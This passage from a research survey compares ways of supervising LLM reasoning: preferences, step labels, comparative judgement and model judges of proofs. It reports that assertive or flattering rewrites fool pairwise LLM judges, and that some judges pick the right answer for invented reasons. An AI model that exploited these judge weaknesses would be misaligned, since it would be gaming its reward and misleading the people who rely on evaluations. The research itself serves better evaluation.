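A reference solution gives raters a common standard. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) had people look for errors in 120 chains about American civil procedure, with about 537 steps in total. The evaluators had answers and explanations from legal experts. One question concerns a woman from Montana who is taking a two-year course in Denver and has no clear plans for afterwards. The expert answer is that her legal home is Denver, because she has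 no definite intention to leave, though many readers would assume it is still Montana. Evaluators who have the expert answer should all mark the same step as wrong, but they would also all be misled if that answer were mistaken.

It is harder to establish how much reference solutions improve human accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues tested only model judges. Receiving the official solution changed the judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, which the researchers describe as small and not statistically significant. Ma and colleagues found a clearer benefit for o3 when it scored proofs from 0 to 7, perhaps because a reference helps more with partial credit than with a single verdict. Neither result shows how much a reference would help people, who may need it more than models do.

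Domain experts can recognize valid steps that other competent people would reject. In disagreements over research-level proofs, Schmitt and colleagues found that a second person grading a solution had sometimes marked it wrong without knowing that a theorem it cited was real and applied to the problem. The person who wrote the problem would be less likely to make that mistake. In REVEAL, specialized knowledge was a factor in 13% of the disputed attribution steps and 8% of the disputed logical steps, so expert raters would probably have resolved only a minority of those disputes. Experts can also differ in their standards, as the mathematicians in Inglis and colleagues' study did.

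Another option is to have a language model point out possible problems before a person decides. After their judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues added summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries made them much faster and better at finding errors, but the researchers didn't measure either improvement.

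They checked whether the summaries made judges more likely to side with the model. Agreement between the judges' verdicts and o4-mini's didn't change significantly after the summaries appeared. This is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't support the reported gain in accuracy. If the summaries had helped judges catch many errors that they had been missing but o4-mini could detect, agreement would probably have risen.

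## Which tells more for the same effort, a preference or marks on each step?

Information theory uses bits to measure how much we learn from a judgement. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A preference between two chains has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, or about 1.6 bits if raters can also declare a tie. A first-error label on a ten-step chain has 11 possible answers, one for each step and one for "no error". If all 11 are equally likely, the label carries log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

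### Why the advantage shrinks

The label carries at most 3.5 bits. If half of the chains are sound and the errors in the rest are equally likely at every step, it carries 2.7 bits. If 90% of the chains are sound, it carries only 0.8 bits, because "no error" is the expected answer. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave raters chains with wrong final answers, which kept their labels informative.

Raters also make mistakes. Suppose a rater gives the right first-error label with probability p, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other ten answers. With H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the information left is:

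preference: 1 − H(p)

first-error label: log₂ 11 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 10

| Rater's accuracy | Preference | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2.66 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 1.82 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.80 bits |

If raters are equally accurate at both tasks, their errors remove a larger share of the information in a preference than in a first-error label. But equal accuracy is unlikely, since picking the better of two chains is usually easier than finding the first step that goes wrong. A rater who is right about 90% of pairs and 50% of first errors provides 0.53 bits per preference and 0.80 bits per label, so a label provides 1.5 times as much information as a preference, compared with 3.5 times with error-free ratings.

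The label's remaining advantage can disappear if it takes longer to give. A preference requires reading two chains, while a first-error label requires reading one, and only as far as the error. But a rater can often choose between two chains by looking at the answers and the point where the chains diverge, whereas a rater who marks steps has to check every line up to the first mistake. In this example, the label is the better use of time only if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as the preference.

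Bits also measure how many distinctions a judgement can record, whether or not anyone needs them. A label marking the first wrong step doesn't help a team that wants clearer writing, while a preference might. But the preference's single bit could also reflect length, tone or a lucky guess.

### The case for comparing

Preferences would regain some ground if people compared more reliably than they scored. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this idea a mathematical form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an item's perceived quality varies from one moment to the next around a stable value, q. In the simplest version of his model:

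P(A beats B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the comparison, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. If A is better than B by σ, the rater should choose A 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the sigmoid, which has nearly the same shape.

A rater's general strictness doesn't affect a comparison between two proofs. Suppose proof A deserves 5.5 out of 7 and proof B deserves 5. A strict rater takes a point off everything and a lenient rater adds one. If the strict rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B, A gets 4.5 and B gets 6, so the worse proof gets the higher score. Either rater would put A ahead if they compared the proofs directly or scored both, so comparisons help most when different people would otherwise score different items.

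Researchers in mathematics education have used this method, called comparative judgement, for work that is hard to mark against a rubric. In *Peer Assessment without Assessment Criteria* (2014), Ian Jones and Lara Alcock had nearly 200 first-year undergraduates compare each other's written answers about multivariable calculus without marking criteria. The rankings from two random halves of the class were similar to each other and to experts' rankings.

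Similar studies cover proofs and explanations. In *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs* (2021), Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition by how well each explained it, and reported extremely high agreement. In *Do Mathematicians and Undergraduates Agree about Explanation Quality?* (2022), Tanya Evans and colleagues had mathematicians make 320 comparisons of ten explanations and undergraduates make another 320. Both groups produced reliable rankings that were consistent with each other.

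This is compatible with the low agreement on explanations in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, because an alpha of 0.3 describes single judgements, while the reliability of comparative judgement describes a ranking built from many. With 320 comparisons of ten explanations, each explanation takes part in 64, so a good deal of random disagreement averages out. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (2019), San Verhavert and colleagues estimated that each item needs about 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7, and 26 to 37 for 0.9.

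Ranking 100 proofs at 12 comparisons per proof takes 600 comparisons, and someone reads each proof 12 times. That may be worthwhile for an exam, but reward models usually train on many more chains, with far fewer judgements of each.

### Comparing against scoring in seven tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared scoring with pairwise choice. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowdworkers, who were randomly assigned to score items or to choose between two at a time. To make the results comparable, the researchers converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scored of two neighbouring items as the one chosen.

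For five tasks, the error below is the share of choices that contradicted the known truth. The tagline and search-result tasks had no right answer, so their error is the share of choices on which workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
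| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one. If they did, scores would contain at least as much information as choices, because each choice could be worked out from the two scores, and converting data can't add information (a theorem called the data processing inequality).

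The speed advantage of comparing is smaller when measured per answer, because the workers who compared saw the same items in pairs and so gave half as many answers in most tasks. Ten photographs required five comparisons at about 6 seconds each, or ten estimates at 7 seconds each. By the same calculation, comparing two taglines took 50 seconds and scoring one took 34. A single comparison was much quicker than a single score only for spelling and distances.

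The spelling task most resembles checking a chain of reasoning, because workers had to find errors in a text. Both formats had their highest error rates on this task, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the answer format made little difference when workers hadn't found the mistakes.

A comparison can be more accurate than a score and still contain less information, so Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives better estimates after combining many judgements. If workers give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error is d × s²/n, where s is the noise in a score. Under Thurstone's model, the error for comparisons also grows with d and shrinks with n. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each one is, whatever the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

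The theory doesn't determine the break-even point between the two formats. For comparisons, the error is d × σ²/n times a factor that the theorem bounds between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ depends on the range of qualities and the noise. If qualities run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1, κ is about 0.022, so the factor could lie anywhere between 0.00002 and 10,000. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

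They did this for three tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. For distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling, scores had a very slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the gap was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons ranked the items better in all three tasks.

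The items in this experiment take seconds to judge, while no one can keep two long reasoning chains in mind at once. The experiment also compares a single score with a single choice. Step labels change what raters judge as well as how they record their judgment, so a rater who scores whole chains inaccurately might still label the steps accurately.

The short explanations that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied are closer to reasoning, and comparing them had no clear advantage over absolute ratings. The ratings had an alpha of 0.48 on the everyday questions and 0.31 on the sentence pairs, both within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 for preferences between unfiltered explanations.

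### When scores and preferences conflict

Some evidence suggests that the two formats measure different things, rather than the same quality with different amounts of noise, so the choice between them may not be only a matter of efficiency. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of Shah and colleagues' tasks and reports stronger evidence of a difference between direct choices and converted scores in the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines.

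In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for such conflicts in judgements of a language model's answers to everyday instructions. Raters scored 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and other raters compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on a larger set. The researchers then checked whether the scores and the comparisons favoured the same response.

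| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal scores, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Unequal scores, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize that the formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In most of those disagreements, one format gave a tie, which is a much milder conflict than opposite winners. Still, the formats would agree on about 33% of the human pairs by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. Even when both formats named a winner, they named different ones about a third of the time.

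Thirteen people scored the responses and 13 others compared them, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. That can't explain the results for GPT-3.5, which judged in both formats. Seeing two responses together also apparently changes what a judge notices, so the conflict doesn't seem to come only from the difference between scoring and choosing. When annotators scored the two responses in a pair side by side, the resulting order differed from the order given by separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. In one example, the raters who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense response down for its density and for ignoring part of the task.

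The evaluation format also affected which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its preferences, then used each to select from 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those from an older OpenAI model, the preference-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the score-trained model raised it to 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the preference-trained model and 5 points with the score-trained model. Evaluating by preference alone would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of training on preferences.

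None of this evidence comes from tests of mathematical reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that correct-or-incorrect marks may be more useful for proofs, because each step is either right or wrong. Raters disagree about gaps in proofs, so the distinction is not always that clear, but an invalid step is still easier to define than a response worth 5 out of 7.

### What a rival makes visible

A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two chains, which helps if the difference is an error but can mislead if it is only in tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with four open models from 2024 as judges. They recorded which of two responses a judge favoured, then had the losing one rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave its factual content unchanged. The rewritten response then won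 about 35% of the time under pairwise comparison, but only 9% when the judge scored each response separately.

Part of this robustness could come from coarse scoring, since a judge that gives nearly every response the same score is hard to mislead but not very useful. In another test, the responses followed formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

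Tripathi and colleagues therefore compared a response that followed every instruction with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. When judges scored the responses separately, they identified the better one about as often as they did without the assertive wording, so they weren't simply ignoring differences. Their pairwise choices became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions.

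The judges' comparisons were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. On another dataset, Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 7.6–10.8% of the cases examined, which can't happen when A, B and C are scored separately.

These results weaken the case for preferences where two chains are nearly equal. A forced choice still adds an entry to the dataset, but the entry may record only which chain sounded more confident. The experiment didn't include people, whose weaknesses may differ, and it tested judgments of how well responses followed instructions rather than whether their reasoning was sound.

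### Marking errors against choosing a winner

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing marks on specific parts of a response with preferences between whole responses. The same group of crowdworkers gave both kinds of feedback, on answers of about 100 words to factual questions rather than on chains of reasoning.

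In the marking task, a worker read one answer alongside passages containing the relevant facts. The worker marked any irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent part, then any false or unsupported claim, and recorded whether the answer left out information. The worker also wrote a corrected version. In the preference task, a worker saw four answers to the same question and compared all six pairs on overall quality, with ties allowed.

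Marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, a worker either marked and corrected one answer or made six comparisons between four answers. The comparisons overlap, since a worker who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. With ties, four answers have 75 possible orders, so six consistent choices carry at most 6.2 bits. Even so, each preference took about one minute, much less than marking an answer.

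Workers agreed more on each kind of mark than on the preferences, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the marks' more concrete definitions. This is the opposite of the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people agree on them more. Workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. Their pace may have lowered agreement on the preferences, since comparing four answers in six minutes leaves about 90 seconds for each, including any time to check it against the passages.

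The reward models trained on this feedback differed in the same direction. The one trained on which of two answers was more complete predicted the human judgement 70.9% of the time. The one trained on overall preferences managed 57.2%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both models judge whole answers and use the Bradley–Terry loss, but they differ in the criterion, so this gap is better evidence for asking a narrower question than for marking individual steps.

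Wu and colleagues then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the model trained on located feedback made clearly fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive statements than the one trained on preferences. The located feedback had targeted these errors. Its answer was also more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Raters preferred its answer overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other model's on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest, but that difference could easily be chance.

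Separate marks also let the researchers adjust the balance between focus and completeness, which a single preference score fixes in advance. By changing the weight on relevance, they could make the model's answers shorter and more focused, or longer and more complete, without collecting new labels. The average length ranged from 75 to 110 words.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of location. Models were trained to continue a text without toxic language, with rewards from an automatic toxicity detector. One model received a single reward at the end, based on the detector's score, while another received the change in toxicity after each sentence. Both kinds of reward add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so only the timing differed. Sentence-level rewards lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and did so in fewer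 training steps. The experiment used no human raters, so it shows that location helps training but not how much effort people would need to provide it.

None of these studies had the same people compare reasoning chains and also mark their steps. A proper test would have the same people do both tasks on the same chains, with equal total time for each, then train two reward models, one on each set of labels, and check both on errors that experts had located. Without such a test, any estimate of how much effort a preference takes relative to a step label for reasoning is a guess based on other kinds of text.

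### Comparing single steps

A preference can also apply to a specific step. If two chains are identical up to some point and differ in the next step, a preference between them must be about that step.

In the face-mask problem, suppose both chains begin by multiplying three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. Chain A continues "6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days", and chain B continues "6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days". A rater who prefers A still provides only one bit, but it clearly refers to the second step. The rater also reads less. To compare two candidates for the eighth step of a ten-step chain, the rater reads nine lines, seven shared and two candidates, instead of the 20 lines in two complete chains.

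In *Step-DPO* (2024), Xin Lai and colleagues trained language models directly on such pairs. Their loss adapts direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))])

Here π(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives to step A after the shared steps, π₀(A) is the probability before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. The function σ is the sigmoid, as in the Bradley–Terry loss.

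Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.20. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.10, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.41 and −0.69, a difference of 1.10. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.46.

Ordinary DPO adds up these logarithms over whole chains. If two chains share an opening, the opening's contribution cancels, so the sound first step is neither rewarded nor penalized. But pairs of complete chains usually start differently. A losing chain might have six good steps before its mistake, and the loss lowers the probability of all six as well as that of the mistake.

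Lai and colleagues built their pairs from chains with wrong final answers. People or GPT-4 found the first wrong step, which became the losing step. The model then retried from the last sound step until it reached the right answer, and the first new step of that successful attempt became the winning step. So each pair began as a first-error label, and an answer key helped turn it into a preference. Training on about 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three percentage points for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

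The nonsensical second step in the original face-mask chain would never become a losing step this way, because the chain's final answer is right. It could even become a winning step. Lai and colleagues recognized this risk and suggested filtering out such steps by hand or with GPT-4.

*rStar-Math* (2025), by Xinyu Guan and colleagues, uses comparisons to cope with noisy automatic scores. Their system searches through many possible next steps and scores each by how often the paths through it reach the right answer, much like a Monte Carlo label. A score of 0.6 may not differ meaningfully from one of 0.7, so a model trained to predict the exact scores would learn noise. Guan and colleagues instead paired each of the two highest-scoring candidates that led to a right answer with each of the two lowest-scoring ones that led to a wrong answer. They trained a "process preference model" on these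 four pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

In tests, this model guided the search better than one trained to predict the scores themselves. The complete system raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, but the search and several rounds of retraining also contributed to that gain. The comparisons are designed to keep only the order of candidates that are far apart and to ignore small differences that are probably noise.

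Steps can also be ranked within a single chain. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024), Wendi Li and Yixuan Li argue that a chain's chance of success should rise with each correct step and drop sharply at an error. Their loss for a correct step t, in simplified form, is:

loss = −ln [exp(r(t)) / (Σ exp(r(correct)) + Σ exp(r(wrong) + m))]

The first sum covers the correct steps up to and including t, the second covers the wrong steps, and m is a margin. Suppose two correct steps score 1 and 2, a wrong step scores 0, and m is 1. The loss for the second correct step is 0.55. Lowering the wrong step's score to −2 reduces the loss to 0.35, because the wrong step is now further below the correct ones.

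This method needs no second chain and can use the labels raters have already given. But a ranking of steps, like a ranking of chains, doesn't show how good the best one is.

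## Can models judge reasoning in place of people?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) needed more than 1,000 hours of expert work to grade about 1,300 university-level proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used an open language model to grade competition proofs for about a sixth of a cent each. Developers already use model judges to label steps and compare chains, but the saving is only worthwhile if the judge usually gives the grade an expert would give.

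### Agreement on averages

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built ProofAutoGrader to grade proofs for 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts scored proofs by 14 public models from 0 to 7, and ProofAutoGrader scored the same proofs. The models' average scores from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

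Luong and colleagues still recommend that people check individual grades. ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs for taking an unconventional approach.

A high correlation can coexist with many such mistakes because random errors mostly cancel out in an average. On the easier problems, the experts' averages ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.64. Suppose that a grader's scores for single proofs were typically 3 points too high or too low, at random. Over 30 proofs, the typical error in a model's average would be only 3/√30 ≈ 0.55 points, and the correlation would be about

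1.64 / √(1.64² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.95

A grader that was nearly useless for single proofs could still rank these models well, because the models differ so much. A high correlation also doesn't rule out constant bias, since adding a point to every score would leave it unchanged. With 170 of Google's internal systems on the harder problems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. If those systems were closer in quality, grading errors would have obscured more of the differences between them.

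Luong and colleagues also tested judges on single proofs, asking them to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The most accurate judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, so kappa was about 0.39. The judges in this test had no reference solution or grading guidelines, so ProofAutoGrader would probably have done better.

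### University-level proofs

QEDBench tests judges on 272 problems from ten fields, including analysis, probability and graph theory. Five models attempted each problem, and 48 experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, and one with only an oversight in its explanation gets 0.9. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9. Two experts graded each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

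Seven model judges then scored the same proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The last figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other columns.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False accepts, as a share of proofs the experts failed | False rejects, as a share of proofs the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
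| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, partly because its errors offset each other. In 1,000 such proofs, it would pass about 128 that the experts failed and fail about 83 that they passed. It would make about 211 wrong decisions, but its total number of passes would be only about 45 too high.

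Gonzalez and colleagues call the difference between a judge's score and the experts' score the alignment gap. It varied by field as well as by judge. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 too low, apparently because it penalized proofs for omitting standard steps that experts accept as implicit. Errors like these don't cancel out over many proofs, so they could make a model that is strong in combinatorics look worse than one that is strong in complex analysis.

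More detailed instructions do not always help. Marking schemes helped o3 in Ma and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.2 Pro's grades hardly changed under a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. Its correlation with the experts on single proofs was 0.69 under the ordinary rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. The experts had graded with the ordinary rubric, so the correlation should have fallen more if the model had followed the stricter one.

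### Panels of cheap judges

Grayzel tested three inexpensive open models on the 1,000 proofs that Luong and colleagues had used. These models received a reference solution, which Luong and colleagues' judges did not. They scored each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 was a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about 100 times as much. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, so neither was clearly better. Failing every proof would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time.

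The full set contains 341 proofs that the human graders passed and 659 that they failed. These are the errors of each model and of two ways of combining their votes, worked out from Grayzel's results:

| Judge or rule | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18.2%) | 38 (11.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (9.6%) | 64 (18.8%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (27.8%) | 16 (4.7%) |
| Pass if at least two judges pass it | 107 (16.2%) | 30 (8.8%) |
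| Pass only if all three judges pass it | 45 (6.8%) | 76 (22.3%) |

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof, rather than a majority, cut false accepts by more than half but more than doubled false rejects. All three judges passed 45 of the 659 failed proofs, whereas they would have passed only about 3 if their errors had been independent. Shared mistakes limit how much extra judges help, as they do with human raters.

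Grayzel had predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the human graders most often on 600 proofs set aside for a final check, but it only tied with the other combinations. On 435 proofs from Ma and colleagues, the unanimous rule again produced fewer false accepts than a majority vote, but it rejected 41.5% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Gemma was the worst single judge on the first set but the best on this one, so a team can't assume that the best judge for one collection of proofs will be the best for another.

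### Repeated votes by one judge

A single model can also review the same solution several times. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review each solution eight times with access to a reference solution. They rejected a solution if any of the eight reviews reported a substantive error.

To test this rule, experts labelled 600 of the solutions without seeing the votes. After weighting the sample to represent all the solutions, Fang and colleagues found that 8.7% of accepted solutions were wrong and 18.1% of rejected ones were right. These percentages have different denominators from those in the two tables above, but since the rule accepted 42.3% of all solutions, it must have accepted about 7% of the flawed ones and rejected about 21% of the sound ones. These rates are very close to those of Grayzel's unanimous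 panel. The rule and the panel both had far lower false-accept rates than the QEDBench judges, although the proofs and the materials given to the judges also differed.

When exactly one of the eight reviews reported an error, the experts accepted the solution 68.4% of the time. Requiring two objections to reject a solution would therefore have cut false rejects roughly in half but increased false accepts by about two-thirds. Rejecting after one objection makes sense when the accepted solutions will become training examples and there are plenty to choose from, but it would be a poor choice for marking a student's only attempt.

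Overall, the eight-vote rule agreed with the experts on 85.9% of solutions, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other (89.4% of the 180 solutions that both labelled).

### When the judge and the human disagree

When the judge and a human grader disagree, the human may be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that human graders made mistakes on 5% of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. At that rate, about 50 of Grayzel's 1,000 human grades would be wrong, and many of those could be among the 121 proofs on which the unanimous panel and the human grader disagreed.

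Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the human's on 22 proofs and the panel's on 18. It matched the human's on 15 of the 25 proofs that only the panel had passed, and on 7 of the 15 that only the human had passed.

GPT-5.5 sided with the human in 22 of 40 cases (55%), but coin tosses would favour the human at least that often about 32% of the time. The sample also contains too many of the panel's false accepts relative to its false rejects, and adjusting for this lowers the human's share to about 52%. A larger sample would measure only how often GPT-5.5 agrees with each side, not which side is right, because GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the panel's weaknesses.

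Some of these disputes may not have a definite answer. GPT-5.5's decision often depended on a convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The scoring scale created other disputes. Of the 45 false accepts, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges couldn't give. A judge that assessed such a proof as mostly right had to give it either a 1 or a 6, and a 6 counted as a pass.

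To find out who was right, independent experts would have to examine the disputed step and agree on what a complete proof requires.

### The right winner for the wrong reason

Many model judges write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. A correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is sound, because there are only two options. Suppose a judge spots the real difference in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. It will choose correctly 75% of the time, and a third of those correct choices will be lucky guesses.

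*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model judges choose the correct response but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences between responses to everyday requests, and had a language model compare each judge's criticisms with the human ones. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialized seven-billion-parameter judge.

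In one example, a model judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the better answer, but for its structure, and described both as factually correct. The human critique had objected to historical inaccuracies in the other answer, so the judge had missed the main problem. Comparing a judge's reasons with a human critique isn't a perfect measure, since a judge that finds a real fault the human didn't mention can also be marked wrong.

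Wang, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of measuring critique quality on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques directly, it matched the labels 49.0% of the time. When it compared their main points with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 85.7%. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the human critique supplied information the model couldn't reliably infer without it.

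### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues used this comparison in reinforcement learning. A judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right response, plus a bonus if its main criticisms match the human critique closely enough. It gets no reward for choosing the wrong response. Most preference datasets contain no written critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge changed.

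A seven-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven tests, compared with 61.6% for one trained the same way without it. The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The judge trained with the bonus also made correct choices with flawed critiques less often than other judges of similar size.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the same weakness using "rationale consistency", or how closely a judge's reasons match the reasons people gave. They report that rewarding both this consistency and the correct choice during training produces better judges than rewarding the correct choice alone.

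Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, follow that paper's evaluation procedure but train smaller parts of the judgement. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria, decides which response is better on each one or declares a tie, and then names an overall winner. Two additions to the usual reward for the right winner train the earlier stages:

- To improve the criteria, the model rereads its own evaluation with a good set of criteria in its prompt. Training reinforces its wording most strongly where those criteria make the wording more probable.
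- To improve the individual verdicts, a separate model judges the two responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the overall winner. The reward is the share of verdicts on which the two models agree.

Suppose STEP-GRM names response A the overall winner and prefers it on all four of its criteria. If the separate model prefers A on two criteria and B on one, and calls the last a tie, the reward for the verdicts is only 0.5, even if A is the right winner. This discourages STEP-GRM from choosing a winner first and then making every criterion support it.

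Chen and colleagues tested the results on HelpSteer3. A language model turned the human feedback into reference evaluations, then compared the judge's criteria and verdicts with them.

| Training | Right winner | Criteria match human feedback | Verdicts right on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Then rewarding only the right winner | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
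| Then full STEP-GRM training | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner improved its choices but made its explanations worse, a decline that the first column doesn't show. The full method improved all three measures, but more than a third of the verdicts on matching criteria were still wrong. The last two columns may also contain errors because they depend on a model's reading of the human feedback.

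### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a proof writer

These three methods were tested mainly on everyday responses, but a verifier of proofs can make the same mistake. Step 2 of the earlier proof that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 doesn't explain the divisibility by 8. A verifier could correctly give the proof half marks while reporting a nonexistent error in step 4. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a training method designed to prevent this.

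1. DeepSeek collected about 17,500 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, so giving 0 to a proof that deserved 0.5 earned 0.5.
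3. Experts then rated the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a correct score with invented criticisms no longer earned full reward.
4. A proof writer learned to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the writer's reward. The other 24% depended on whether the writer's score for its own proof was close to the verifier's, and whether the meta-verifier found its assessment sound.
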